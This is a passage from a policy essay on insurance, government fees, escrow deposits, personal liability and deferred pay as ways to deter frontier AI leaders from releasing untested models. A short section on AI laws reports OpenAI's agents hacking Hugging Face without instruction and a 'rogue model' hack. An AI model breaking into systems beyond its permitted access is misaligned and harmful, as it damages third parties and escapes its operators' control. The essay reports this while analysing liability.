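Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is a less hopeful precedent. In a 2025 paper to which Trout responds, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers have struggled to judge a particular company's security. Attackers keep changing their methods, and premiums depend mostly on easily checked traits, such as a customer's size and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect an AI developer's safety work to be at least as hard for insurers to judge. They also found that insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information after an attack, which reduces the customer's liability but makes further harm more likely.

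Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their policies well overall. The NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion in 2017, but their claims that year came to only 32% of premiums. He attributes a sharp rise in losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic. These figures show that insurers charged enough overall to cover their claims, but not that they made any customer safer.

His better reply is that an insurer can demand a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover a company that lets staff log in with only a password. This works when experts already know which precautions are effective, but AI developers have few proven precautions against a catastrophe.

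In the release example, the premium discourages an early release only if it is higher for an untested model than for a tested one. If the insurer prices crudely, looking only at the company's size and revenue, the leader pays the same in both cases, and the premium gives them no reason to finish the tests. Trout points out that crude premiums could still slow the whole industry by making large-scale AI work more expensive.

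### Pricing a risk without a record

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims. For an accident that has never happened, they have to model how it might happen. Trout finds that they do this fairly well when they know the danger exists, and very badly when they have not thought of it. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, American insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

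Insurers already know an AI catastrophe is possible, so in that respect it resembles a nuclear meltdown more than the 2001 terrorist attacks. But nearly all the expertise needed to estimate its likelihood is inside the companies that would buy the insurance. Trout suggests developers could lend engineers to a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators have done for their own safety programmes, but those engineers would be judging either their employer or its competitors.

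By the end of 2025, insurers were unintentionally covering many everyday AI losses, because older policies for professional mistakes, injuries or cyberattacks did not mention AI. Some had begun to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, announced exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Specialists such as Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer, and large insurers including Chubb and Munich Re, were selling policies designed for AI, but only for small and medium losses.

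Hardly anyone had cover for an AI catastrophe. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few of them might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the amount insured, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects the market to fail at amounts much above $500 million.

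### A compulsory scheme for the largest developers

Trout therefore wants governments to create the market. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes, including infrastructure failures and attacks with biological weapons. Each would need about $2 billion or more of cover from a financially strong insurer. A developer could not use a captive, an insurance company that it owns, because it would have little reason to challenge its parent.

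He hopes the developers would form a mutual insurer, which could return any surplus to them and pay for safety research they all need. If they refused, the government would make ordinary insurers pool their money and offer cover at a higher price. He sees much less reason to make insurance compulsory for everyday product accidents, the part of the market his employer already serves.

In the release example, the leader bears 2% of any premium the company pays. The table leaves out the interest the insurer could earn before a claim, and the insurer's profit.

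| Cover bought on release day (all figures hypothetical) | Fair premium for a 1% risk | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $0.4 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $4 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $20 million |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $2 billion |

Even $100 billion of cover, five times what Trout thinks insurers could provide for one company, would add only $20 million to the leader's costs, compared with a gain of $1 billion. The catastrophe would still bankrupt the company, so the leader's expected loss would stay at $110 million. The company would have to buy about $5 trillion of cover for the premium to cancel the leader's gain, but all American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion of spare capital.

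In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed making developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes up to a cap. He argued that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce how much AI work they did without making them more careful. In the release example, though, doing less is the right decision for society.

With coverage limits that insurers can afford, the scheme would have to rely on the insurer's power to refuse cover. If the law forbids a release without cover and the insurer will not cover an untested model, the leader has to finish the tests. But an insurer with $2 billion at stake expects the early release to cost it only $20 million, and a company that stands to gain $50 billion would gladly pay more than $20 million for an exception. A mutual insurer owned by AI companies might be stricter, since its other members would fear for the industry's reputation, but they would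 also be competitors with a commercial interest in delaying the launch.

### A government fee set by experts

The government could charge developers for the harm that private insurers cannot cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government promise to pay for AI disasters and charge a fee to every developer that trains a model above a certain level of computing power. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate how likely each kind is.

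If the fee equalled the whole $100 billion of expected harm, the leader's share would be $2 billion and the release would no longer be profitable. Even if the government discounted the harm at 3% a year for ten years, the fee would be $74 billion and the leader's share about $1.5 billion. The fee would deter the leader even if the government did not have the $10 trillion needed to compensate victims fully.

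The result depends on experts giving honest estimates. Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It works as follows:

1. Each expert privately answers a question, such as whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster within ten years.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
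3. The organisers compare the share who gave an answer, x, with the typical prediction, y. Everyone who gave that answer scores ln(x/y), so an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.
4. Experts also earn points for accurate predictions, and the organisers pay them according to their total scores.

Suppose the experts all predict that 25% will answer yes, but 40% do. Each yes scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and each no scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually predict more yes answers than a sceptic would. That expert therefore expects the group to underestimate the yes answers, so an honest yes looks like the best choice. Sceptics have the same reason to answer no. Honesty is the best strategy only if experts expect most of the others to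 be honest too.

A developer could save far more by giving answers that lower its fee than it could earn from the survey. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, surveying many more independent experts than developers, and fining anyone who colludes. But a developer would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because its answers would affect only its competitors' fees.

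The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards experts for answering sincerely, but their answers can still be wrong. If they estimate the added risk at 0.4 percentage points instead of 1, the fee falls to $40 billion, the leader's share is $800 million, and the release goes ahead.

The timing of the fee also matters. Trout would charge it for each training run and recommends tying it to the computing power used. The company would have paid before the model was ready, so finishing the tests would not reduce the fee. To influence the release, the government would have to charge the fee on release day and reduce it for a tested model. Trout criticises the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants on similar grounds. They depended only on a plant's maximum power, so owners could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

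He would return some of the money to developers by matching what they spend on safety research. The matching formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum, which favours projects that many developers support. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, bringing the project's total to $16 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

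### Making competitors pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making other frontier developers pay the damages that a failed company could not. American states have similar funds that pay the customers of failed insurers. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, judged by measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. In the simplest version, competitors would pay only after the company at fault had exhausted its own resources. Friedman would allow exceptions, for example to save a company close to a major safety breakthrough.

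Suppose the other developers in the release example are worth $8 trillion in total. After a catastrophe, the company at fault would pay $550 billion and the others up to $8 trillion, so the victims could recover most of the $10 trillion. The leader's expected loss would still be $110 million, because the leader loses the whole stake whether or not the competitors pay. But the competitors would now face an expected loss of $80 billion, or about $60 billion today at 3%. Because this exceeds the $50 billion the company gains from the early release, the competitors would have a strong reason to try to prevent it.

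Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on outside audits and forming mutual insurers that charge risky members more. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law if necessary. This approach relies on competitors, who understand the technology better than most regulators do, but they would still need to find out that a company had skipped its tests.

The nuclear industry's experience suggests that this threat may be too remote. Congress introduced shared payments for reactor owners in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners did not set up an effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island. AI developers might also be unable to pay, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably reduce every developer's value. And they would owe nothing unless a court first held that company liable.

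### Money posted before release

A government could instead require a company to deposit money with an independent holder, known as an escrow agent, before releasing a model. The company would get the money back with interest after a fixed period if no disaster had occurred. With a surety bond, a financial firm guarantees the payment, so the company does not have to deposit the full amount.

A deposit guarantees some money for victims, because the company cannot spend it or pay it out to shareholders beforehand. It does less to deter the leader. If the company in the release example deposited $100 billion, it would lose that money in a catastrophe, but without the deposit it would lose the same amount from its other assets. The leader would lose the same $11 billion stake either way.

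The deposit could still hurt an impatient leader by tying up their $2 billion share of it for ten years. If the money earned 3% interest while the leader discounted at 15%, the delay would feel like a loss of about $1.3 billion, enough to prevent the release. A leader who discounted at 3% would feel no loss, and neither would one who could sell their shares to investors who valued the deposit in full. An impatient leader would feel the same loss even if the model were perfectly safe. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

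A deposit would be a stronger deterrent if the company could lose it even when no catastrophe occurred. Suppose the company had to forfeit more than $50 billion for releasing the model before an outside examiner confirmed that it had finished the tests. Releasing early would then cost the company more than it gained, however unlikely the leader thought a disaster was. The examiner would only need to check whether the company had done the tests, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

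## Making leaders personally liable

The company pays damages, premiums and deposits, so they affect a leader only through the value of the leader's shares. Lawmakers could instead let victims, shareholders or prosecutors pursue the leader directly. Current law rarely allows this, particularly in Delaware, whose law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm.

### How leaders avoid paying

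Limited liability protects shareholders, but managers can still be liable for their own acts. A chief executive who orders staff to ignore a known danger can personally owe damages to the people it harms. Victims usually sue the company instead, because it has more money and they need not prove the executive's own part in the harm.

Shareholders can also sue directors for mismanaging the company. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors personally liable for agreeing to sell their company after a two-hour meeting. The next year, the state's legislature let companies add an exculpation clause to their charters, excusing directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. Since 2022 it can also protect senior officers, though not when the claim belongs to the company.

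Indemnification covers much of the remaining liability. A company can repay its leaders' legal costs, settlements and damages if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests. It generally cannot repay damages that a leader owes to the company, because it would be paying itself, but directors' and officers' insurance can cover those too. These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud only after a court's final ruling that it occurred, which gives both sides a reason to settle before then.

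*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in the roughly 25 years from 1980 in which outside directors of listed American companies, meaning those who were not also executives, paid damages or settlements with their own money. The best known followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

### Ignoring a known risk

Because an exculpation clause cannot excuse bad faith, directors remain liable for a complete failure of oversight. Lawyers call suits over such failures *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 case about a health-care company whose employees had broken the law. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. The judge in *Caremark* wrote that this was possibly "the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

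Courts have since let some claims about deadly products go ahead. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had no regular process for discussing food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes killed 346 people, and they settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers have a duty of oversight too.

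Caremark claims are most likely to succeed when the company has broken the law. Delaware judges dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had overlooked the risks of mortgage lending, and that the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, had neglected cybersecurity before a major hack, because they saw these mainly as business risks. California's SB 53 helps future plaintiffs by requiring large AI developers to follow their own published safety plans. A board that ignored warnings that its company was breaking its plan would be ignoring a violation of the law.

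A duty to the company is still a poor remedy for harm to strangers. In the release example, the early release makes money for shareholders, so the leader is serving them well. Victims could benefit from a Caremark claim mainly if the company went bankrupt and its trustee sued the directors on behalf of everyone it owed money to.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue them for getting the balance wrong, and in a listed company those shareholders must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many Anthropic employees own more than that. The directors would face a lenient test, since Delaware accepts an informed, disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself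 give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a disinterested failure to balance these interests does not count as bad faith, so the exculpation clause still protects the directors from damages.

### Bankers who could lose their own money

Nineteenth-century bankers had less protection. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses a change in marriage law to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Before the change, a husband gained control of his wife's property, and his creditors could take much of it. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Bank presidents who married at different times could therefore have different amounts to lose.

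Banks whose presidents had married after the change borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest among the presidents whose liability had fallen most. Presidents who married later may also have been younger, which could explain some of the recklessness, but age alone would not easily explain why the effects grew with the drop in liability.

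Bankers with more to lose might also have refused useful loans. Koudijs and colleagues checked this with about 1,000 firms from the 1870 manufacturing census. Firms were more likely to use steam power, then an expensive new technology, in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the presidents in charge of that capital had married before or after the law changed.

Many American bank shareholders had double liability. If the bank failed, they lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' par value, a fixed sum set when the bank issued them. By 1930, the federal government and 34 states required double liability, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*. Ten states had ordinary limited liability, Colorado had triple liability and California had unlimited liability.

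Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder liability and bank failure*, compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress. To rule out differences between the states' economies, they also looked at nationally regulated banks, which followed the same rules everywhere, and the result held.

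A Cato Institute research brief nevertheless calls the evidence on double liability mixed. A comparison of national banks in New York and New Jersey with state banks there that belonged to the Federal Reserve system found no evidence that double liability reduced risk-taking before the Depression. Depositors who expected shareholders to cover their losses had less reason to monitor the bank. They were also less likely to withdraw their money in the crisis, which could explain some of the 29% gap even if double liability did not make bankers lend more carefully.

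The New England study is the closer parallel to an AI company because it concerns the people who made the decisions. But a bank president's property could cover a meaningful part of a local bank's losses. If double liability applied in the release example, shareholders would owe an additional amount equal to what their shares had been worth, and victims would recover 11 cents on the dollar instead of 5.5. The shareholders' expected loss would rise to $11 billion, still far below their $50 billion gain, and the leader's would rise from $110 million to $220 million.

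### Duties on named managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain created the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016. It requires every top manager of a bank to have a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

Regulators have used these powers sparingly. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself paid £48.65 million. In a 2020 review, about 95% of firms told one regulator that the regime had improved behaviour, though they had an incentive to say so. A separate British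 law allows up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that makes a bank fail, but prosecutors are not known to have used it.

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, prosecutors can convict an executive who had the power to prevent a violation, even if the executive neither intended it nor knew about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain was found liable for rats in a warehouse and fined $250. Two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in jail after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Much longer sentences require proof that the executive knew of the violation. Stewart Parnell, the chief executive of a peanut company, got 28 years in 2015 for knowingly shipping contaminated food.

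Such cases are exceptions. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined agreements between 2001 and 2014 in which American prosecutors spared a company from conviction in return for payments and reforms. Prosecutors charged employees in only about a third of the cases he examined.

### Prison and bans in the release example

In the release example, taking everything the leader owns adds little to their expected loss. The catastrophe already wipes out the $11 billion stake, so personal liability can only take wealth held elsewhere. If that wealth is $5 billion, a 1% risk of losing it adds $50 million.

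Personal liability matters more after an accident the company could survive. Suppose victims win $50 billion and a court makes the leader personally pay $10 billion of it. If the leader also bears 2% of the remaining $40 billion, the total loss is about $10.8 billion, and a 9% chance of such an accident is enough to cancel the leader's gain from release. Indemnification or insurance would undo this, so the law would have to forbid both.

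A prison sentence avoids this problem because nobody else can serve it, and its deterrent effect does not depend on the leader's wealth. In the earlier calculation, a bold leader valued the rest of their life at about $21 billion and a cautious one at $11 trillion. Suppose prison would take away a tenth of that value and a catastrophe would certainly lead to conviction.

| Personal penalty (all figures hypothetical) | Chance | Added expected loss, bold leader | Added expected loss, cautious leader |
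|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $5 billion held outside the company | 1% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Prison after a catastrophe | 1% | $21 million | $11 billion |
| Prison for releasing before the tests are complete | 50% | $1.05 billion | $550 billion |

The threat of prison after a catastrophe stops the cautious leader, even at a 15% discount rate, but barely affects the bold one. Punishing leaders for releasing an AI system early stops both, because conviction is far more likely and does not depend on a disaster, just as a leader can forfeit a deposit for skipping tests without one.

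A ban from the industry would take away a leader's influence and chance of making history. If a leader would give up more than $2 billion to stay in charge, a 50% chance of a ban for skipping the tests is enough to prevent the release. Unlike a fine, a ban also removes a reckless decision-maker.

### Careful people and written warnings

Harsh penalties for disasters could drive away the people the public would most want in charge. A candidate who thinks the job carries a 1% chance of prison will be more reluctant to take it than one who thinks the chance is 0.01%, so these penalties favour optimists. Penalties for skipping a required precaution do not have this effect, because careful candidates expect to take the precaution anyway.

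Liability is also a stronger deterrent for directors who have nothing to gain from a release. An outside director with $10 million in savings and no shares would be risking those savings for other people's benefit by approving a release before the tests were finished, and would probably vote to finish them. The same director might also block a release that was worth the risk.

If liability depends on what a leader knew, a written warning becomes evidence against them. In 2014, after a faulty ignition switch had killed people, some General Motors employees told an internal inquiry that they took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers did not want any. A Caremark claim over ignored warnings creates the same temptation to avoid written records, though the duty to have a reporting system limits it. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, ignorance is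 no defence, so an executive benefits from hearing about problems early. The British regime's test of reasonable steps gives managers a reason to record what they did.

Naming one person as responsible can also put the blame on the wrong person. At TSB, the regulator fined the chief information officer, not the chief executive. An AI company could likewise make its head of safety responsible for a release that only the chief executive can stop.

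### AI laws and named individuals

The main American AI safety laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, fine developers, not individual executives. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to making executives personally liable. According to the California Legislature, one draft required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 is its narrower successor, according to the California State Assembly.

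Financial law already makes company leaders personally liable. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive of every listed company to certify its accounts, and wilfully certifying false ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic has had to meet this requirement since it went public, but no American law requires its chief executive to certify its safety tests in the same way.

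Existing criminal law is poorly suited to AI accidents. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, no employee had told them to break in. The law professor Paul Ohm later told a Senate hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit prosecutions, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that after several such incidents, a company can no longer claim it didn't know what its agents might do.

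Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, as reported by 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Because "should have known" is enough, a company would gain less protection by avoiding written warnings. Murphy said executives could go to prison, but the reported terms apply to developers and operators and don't assign a duty to any particular officer.

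Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in July 2026, comes closer to the British model. Outside auditors would assess whether a large developer had designated senior staff to carry out its safety plan and given them enough power to do so. The penalty for breaking these rules, up to $1 million per violation per day, would still fall on the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act would also penalise developers, by up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

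Two proposals could make leaders personally liable. Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI helps people commit crimes, and Forkast, a news site, reports that liability would extend to those who own, control or profit from the systems. In Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would set a prison sentence of up to 20 years for anyone who tries to violate a ban on superintelligence or a temporary pause on advanced AI development. Prosecutors could act before a catastrophe. But the bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so a leader could reasonably ask whether existing models already qualify.

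## Deferred pay, clawbacks and safety targets

Personal liability depends on courts and prosecutors, who usually act after the harm. A company's board can put a leader's money at risk sooner, through the terms of their pay. Under deferral, the company holds back earned pay for several years and can reduce or cancel it during that time. Under a clawback, it takes back pay it has already handed over. The company can also pay leaders partly in claims that lose value when it cannot meet its debts, or tie bonuses to safety targets. Most of the evidence comes from banks, whose regulators turned their attention to pay after the 2008 financial crisis.

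### Keeping leaders invested

If the leader in the release example can sell the whole stake soon after the launch, they collect $11 billion, and whoever bought the shares bears the loss if the catastrophe happens ten years later. A ten-year ban on selling restores the leader's expected loss of $110 million.

Few real proposals require such a long wait. Bhagat, Bolton and Romano (2014), in *Getting Incentives Right*, sort the reforms proposed after the financial crisis into long-deferred shares, clawbacks and debt-based pay. Bhagat and Romano had earlier suggested that bank executives keep their shares until two to four years after leaving the job. Under that rule, a lab leader who left five years after the release could sell seven to nine years after it, before the catastrophe.

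A ban on selling shares makes the leader think like a patient shareholder, but in the release example even patient shareholders want the early release. The banking crisis is one test of whether leaders with large, long-held stakes are any more careful.

### Bank chiefs before and after the crash

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared the shares and options that the chief executives of 95 American banks held at the end of 2006 with the banks' performance from July 2007 to December 2008. The median chief executive had $35.6 million invested in the bank, more than eight times their annual pay.

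Banks whose chiefs had more money at stake did no better, and on some measures did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the stake by how much a chief gained when the share price rose 1%. When that figure was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), the bank's return to shareholders was 9.6 percentage points lower. The percentage of the bank that the chief owned had no clear relation to performance, and neither did cash bonuses once the researchers allowed for the bank's size and valuation. The chiefs did not sell their shares before the crash, so they lost heavily. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chiefs took risks they thought shareholders would welcome, and did not see the disaster coming.

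In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected that executives lost only part of what they had earned from the boom when the crash came. They added up what the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had taken out since 2000.

| Top five executives, 2000 to 2008 (2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
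| Value of holdings at the start | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses | More than $300 million | More than $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |
| Total taken out | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |

Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million on paper between the share price's peak and the bankruptcy. Yet both banks' executive teams ended the period well ahead, while investors who held the shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses.

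The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold all their shares. They argue that executives who can cash out on this year's results have an incentive to raise those results at the risk of a large loss later, whether or not that incentive drove their decisions in 2008. Deferring pay would have removed the incentive, but it could not have made anyone see the danger. Anthropic's founders have so far cashed out a much smaller share of their wealth than the Bear Stearns and Lehman executives had.

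Large executive shareholdings can also make a crisis worse. A struggling bank may need to sell new shares or merge with a stronger one, but a chief executive with a large stake has a personal reason to resist because either step would dilute it.

### What it costs to wait

In *Only Time Will Tell* (2019), the economists Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp work out how long a company should hold back pay when the effects of a decision take years to appear. Waiting reveals more about whether the manager was careful. But managers are usually more impatient than their companies, so they demand more money if it is paid later.

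A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose being careful means giving up something worth K to the manager, and the company offers a bonus b after t years if nothing has gone wrong. The chance of a clean record is p for a careful manager and q for a careless one, and the manager discounts at a rate r_M. The bonus makes care worthwhile if

b × (p − q) × e^(−r_M t) ≥ K

For a company that discounts at the lower rate r_C, the cheapest such bonus has an expected cost today of

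K × e^((r_M − r_C) t) / (1 − q/p)

As time passes, careless managers are more likely to be found out, so q/p falls and the bonus gets cheaper. But the gap between the two discount rates makes it more expensive. The table assumes that q/p falls by about 10% a year.

| Years until payment (hypothetical) | Cost as a multiple of K, rates 3 points apart | Cost as a multiple of K, rates 12 points apart |
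|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

The company does best to pay the impatient manager after about six years and the more patient one after more than ten.

This scheme fails when the catastrophe is rare, because a clean record is then almost no evidence that the leader acted safely. In the release example, a leader who releases early still has a 99% chance of avoiding the added disaster over ten years, so q/p is 0.99. To persuade a leader who discounts at 15% to give up the $1 billion gain, the company would have to promise a bonus of about $390 billion in ten years, which is most of the company's value. At a 3% discount rate, the bonus would still have to be about $120 billion.

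### Rules that force banks to defer

After the financial crisis, governments began regulating the timing of bankers' pay. Britain made banks defer senior staff's bonuses for three to seven years and allowed clawback for seven to ten. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, a second paper by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), examines whether such rules make bankers more careful. It assumes that bankers took excessive risks because their shareholders wanted them to, expecting governments to rescue failing banks. A deferral rule does not change what shareholders want, and they can rewrite any part of the contract that the rule does not cover.

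The deferral rule works like a tax on incentive pay, so its effect depends on whether it raises the cost of rewarding careful behaviour more than the cost of rewarding careless behaviour. A modest delay reliably helps if managers have attractive offers elsewhere, because the company then cannot cut their total pay. Its only way to demand more care is to wait for more information before paying, which the rule pushes it to do anyway. A very long delay always backfires, because greater care requires a larger bonus, larger bonuses cost more to defer, and shareholders respond by asking for less care. A clawback that covers only bonuses adds little, because a bank can move the money into salary.

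There is some evidence that banks do this. When British regulators relaxed their rules in October 2025, they said they hoped to reverse a trend towards more fixed pay (Prudential Regulation Authority, *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, 2025). The change cut the longest wait for senior bankers from eight years (seven of deferral and up to one more before they could sell) to four, and let banks pay part of the deferred bonus after one year instead of three. On a £1 million bonus, a bank now has to defer £468,000, down from £600,000.

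According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), the regulators chose four years because their internal analysis showed that 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years had come to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. For the remaining 30%, they rely on clawback and on their expectation that firms freeze unpaid awards during an investigation. In the release example, pay deferred under a four-year rule would have been paid out in full six years before the catastrophe.

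Moderate deferral might suit AI companies better than it suits banks. Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge* describes companies of all sizes paying heavily for executives with AI expertise, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) expect a modest delay in pay to work under that condition. However, they assume that shareholders set the manager's contract, and founders may have more say over it than other shareholders at a founder-led company. Hoffmann and colleagues also prefer a different remedy to deferral, which is to make shareholders put up more of their own money so that they want less risk to begin with.

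### What a clawback can reach

The American clawback rule applies only when a company corrects a material error in its accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule in 2022, and since late 2023 stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses if an executive would have earned less on the corrected figures. The rule covers the previous three years, even if the executive did nothing wrong. But it applies only to pay that depends on financial results or the share price, not to shares that vest because an executive stays at the company.

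In the release example, it would recover nothing. The company made the profits it reported, so there is no error to correct, even if the model later kills many people. A board can write a broader clawback into its own contracts, but it would still have to recover the money. The leader may have spent it, given it away or moved abroad, and can contest the claim in court. Cancelling pay that the company still holds avoids most of these problems.

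Bilanz's *Nun will der Bund den Bankern an die Boni* (2026) reports that after the bank Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss government wants its financial regulator to be able to force banks to cancel bonuses and even to make bankers repay them, though true clawbacks remain difficult.

### Pay that behaves like a loan

Longer vesting and clawbacks mostly protect shareholders. Bebchuk and Spamann (2010), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, argue that protecting shareholders cannot solve the main problem in a bank. Shareholders receive the gains from a gamble while creditors and taxpayers bear much of the loss, so a chief executive whose interests match the shareholders' will take more risk than is good for society. Their earlier article (2009) proposes also linking executives' pay to the gains and losses of bondholders, preferred shareholders and the taxpayers who insure deposits.

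A hypothetical company has $100 million of assets and owes creditors $100 million. It can do nothing, or take a gamble with equal odds of leaving it with $150 million or $30 million. The gamble loses $10 million on average, but a chief executive who owns 1% of the shares would favor it, because those shares are worth nothing if the company does nothing and $250,000 on average if it gambles. If the chief executive also holds 1% of the debt, the shares and debt together are worth $1 million if the company does nothing and $900,000 on average if it gambles, so the chief executive would decline the gamble.

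Inside debt is money a company owes its own executives, usually as pensions or deferred pay, which they may lose if it goes bankrupt. Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, show why this can work better than a bonus for staying solvent. A solvency bonus disappears in any bankruptcy, so it gives a chief executive who expects bankruptcy no reason to limit the damage. One who holds debt still has a reason, because the payout depends on how much the company has left. As Edmans puts it in City AM, a chief executive paid only in shares is no worse off in a severe bankruptcy than in a mild one, and "might as well gamble." He and Liu do not recommend equal proportions of debt and shares, because in most cases a chief executive needs more shares as an incentive to work hard at raising the company's value.

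Many chief executives already held inside debt, but investors didn't know how much. In a summary that Small (2010) posted on a Harvard Law School forum, Edmans and Liu explain that American companies began disclosing it fully only in 2007, when it turned out that some chief executives held more debt than shares. Researchers could then compare banks by how much inside debt their chief executives held. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) studied 371 banks with about 72% of the assets of all insured American banks. Those whose chief executives had more debt relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default at the end of 2008 and performed better in the crisis. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (van Bekkum, 2016) found that banks with more inside debt also lost less market value and had lower volatility and a lower probability of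 distress.

These results could arise without the pay changing anyone's behaviour, because cautious people may accept such pay more readily or cautious banks may be more likely to offer it. Bennett and colleagues found that government supervisors already rated the banks with more inside debt as better managed in 2006, which fits either of these explanations as well as an effect of pay. They tried to isolate the effect of pay by using the chief executive's age and the state's income tax rate to predict inside debt, and still found the link with risk. But older chief executives may be more cautious whatever their contracts contain, so age is a doubtful way to separate the effect of pay from that of caution.

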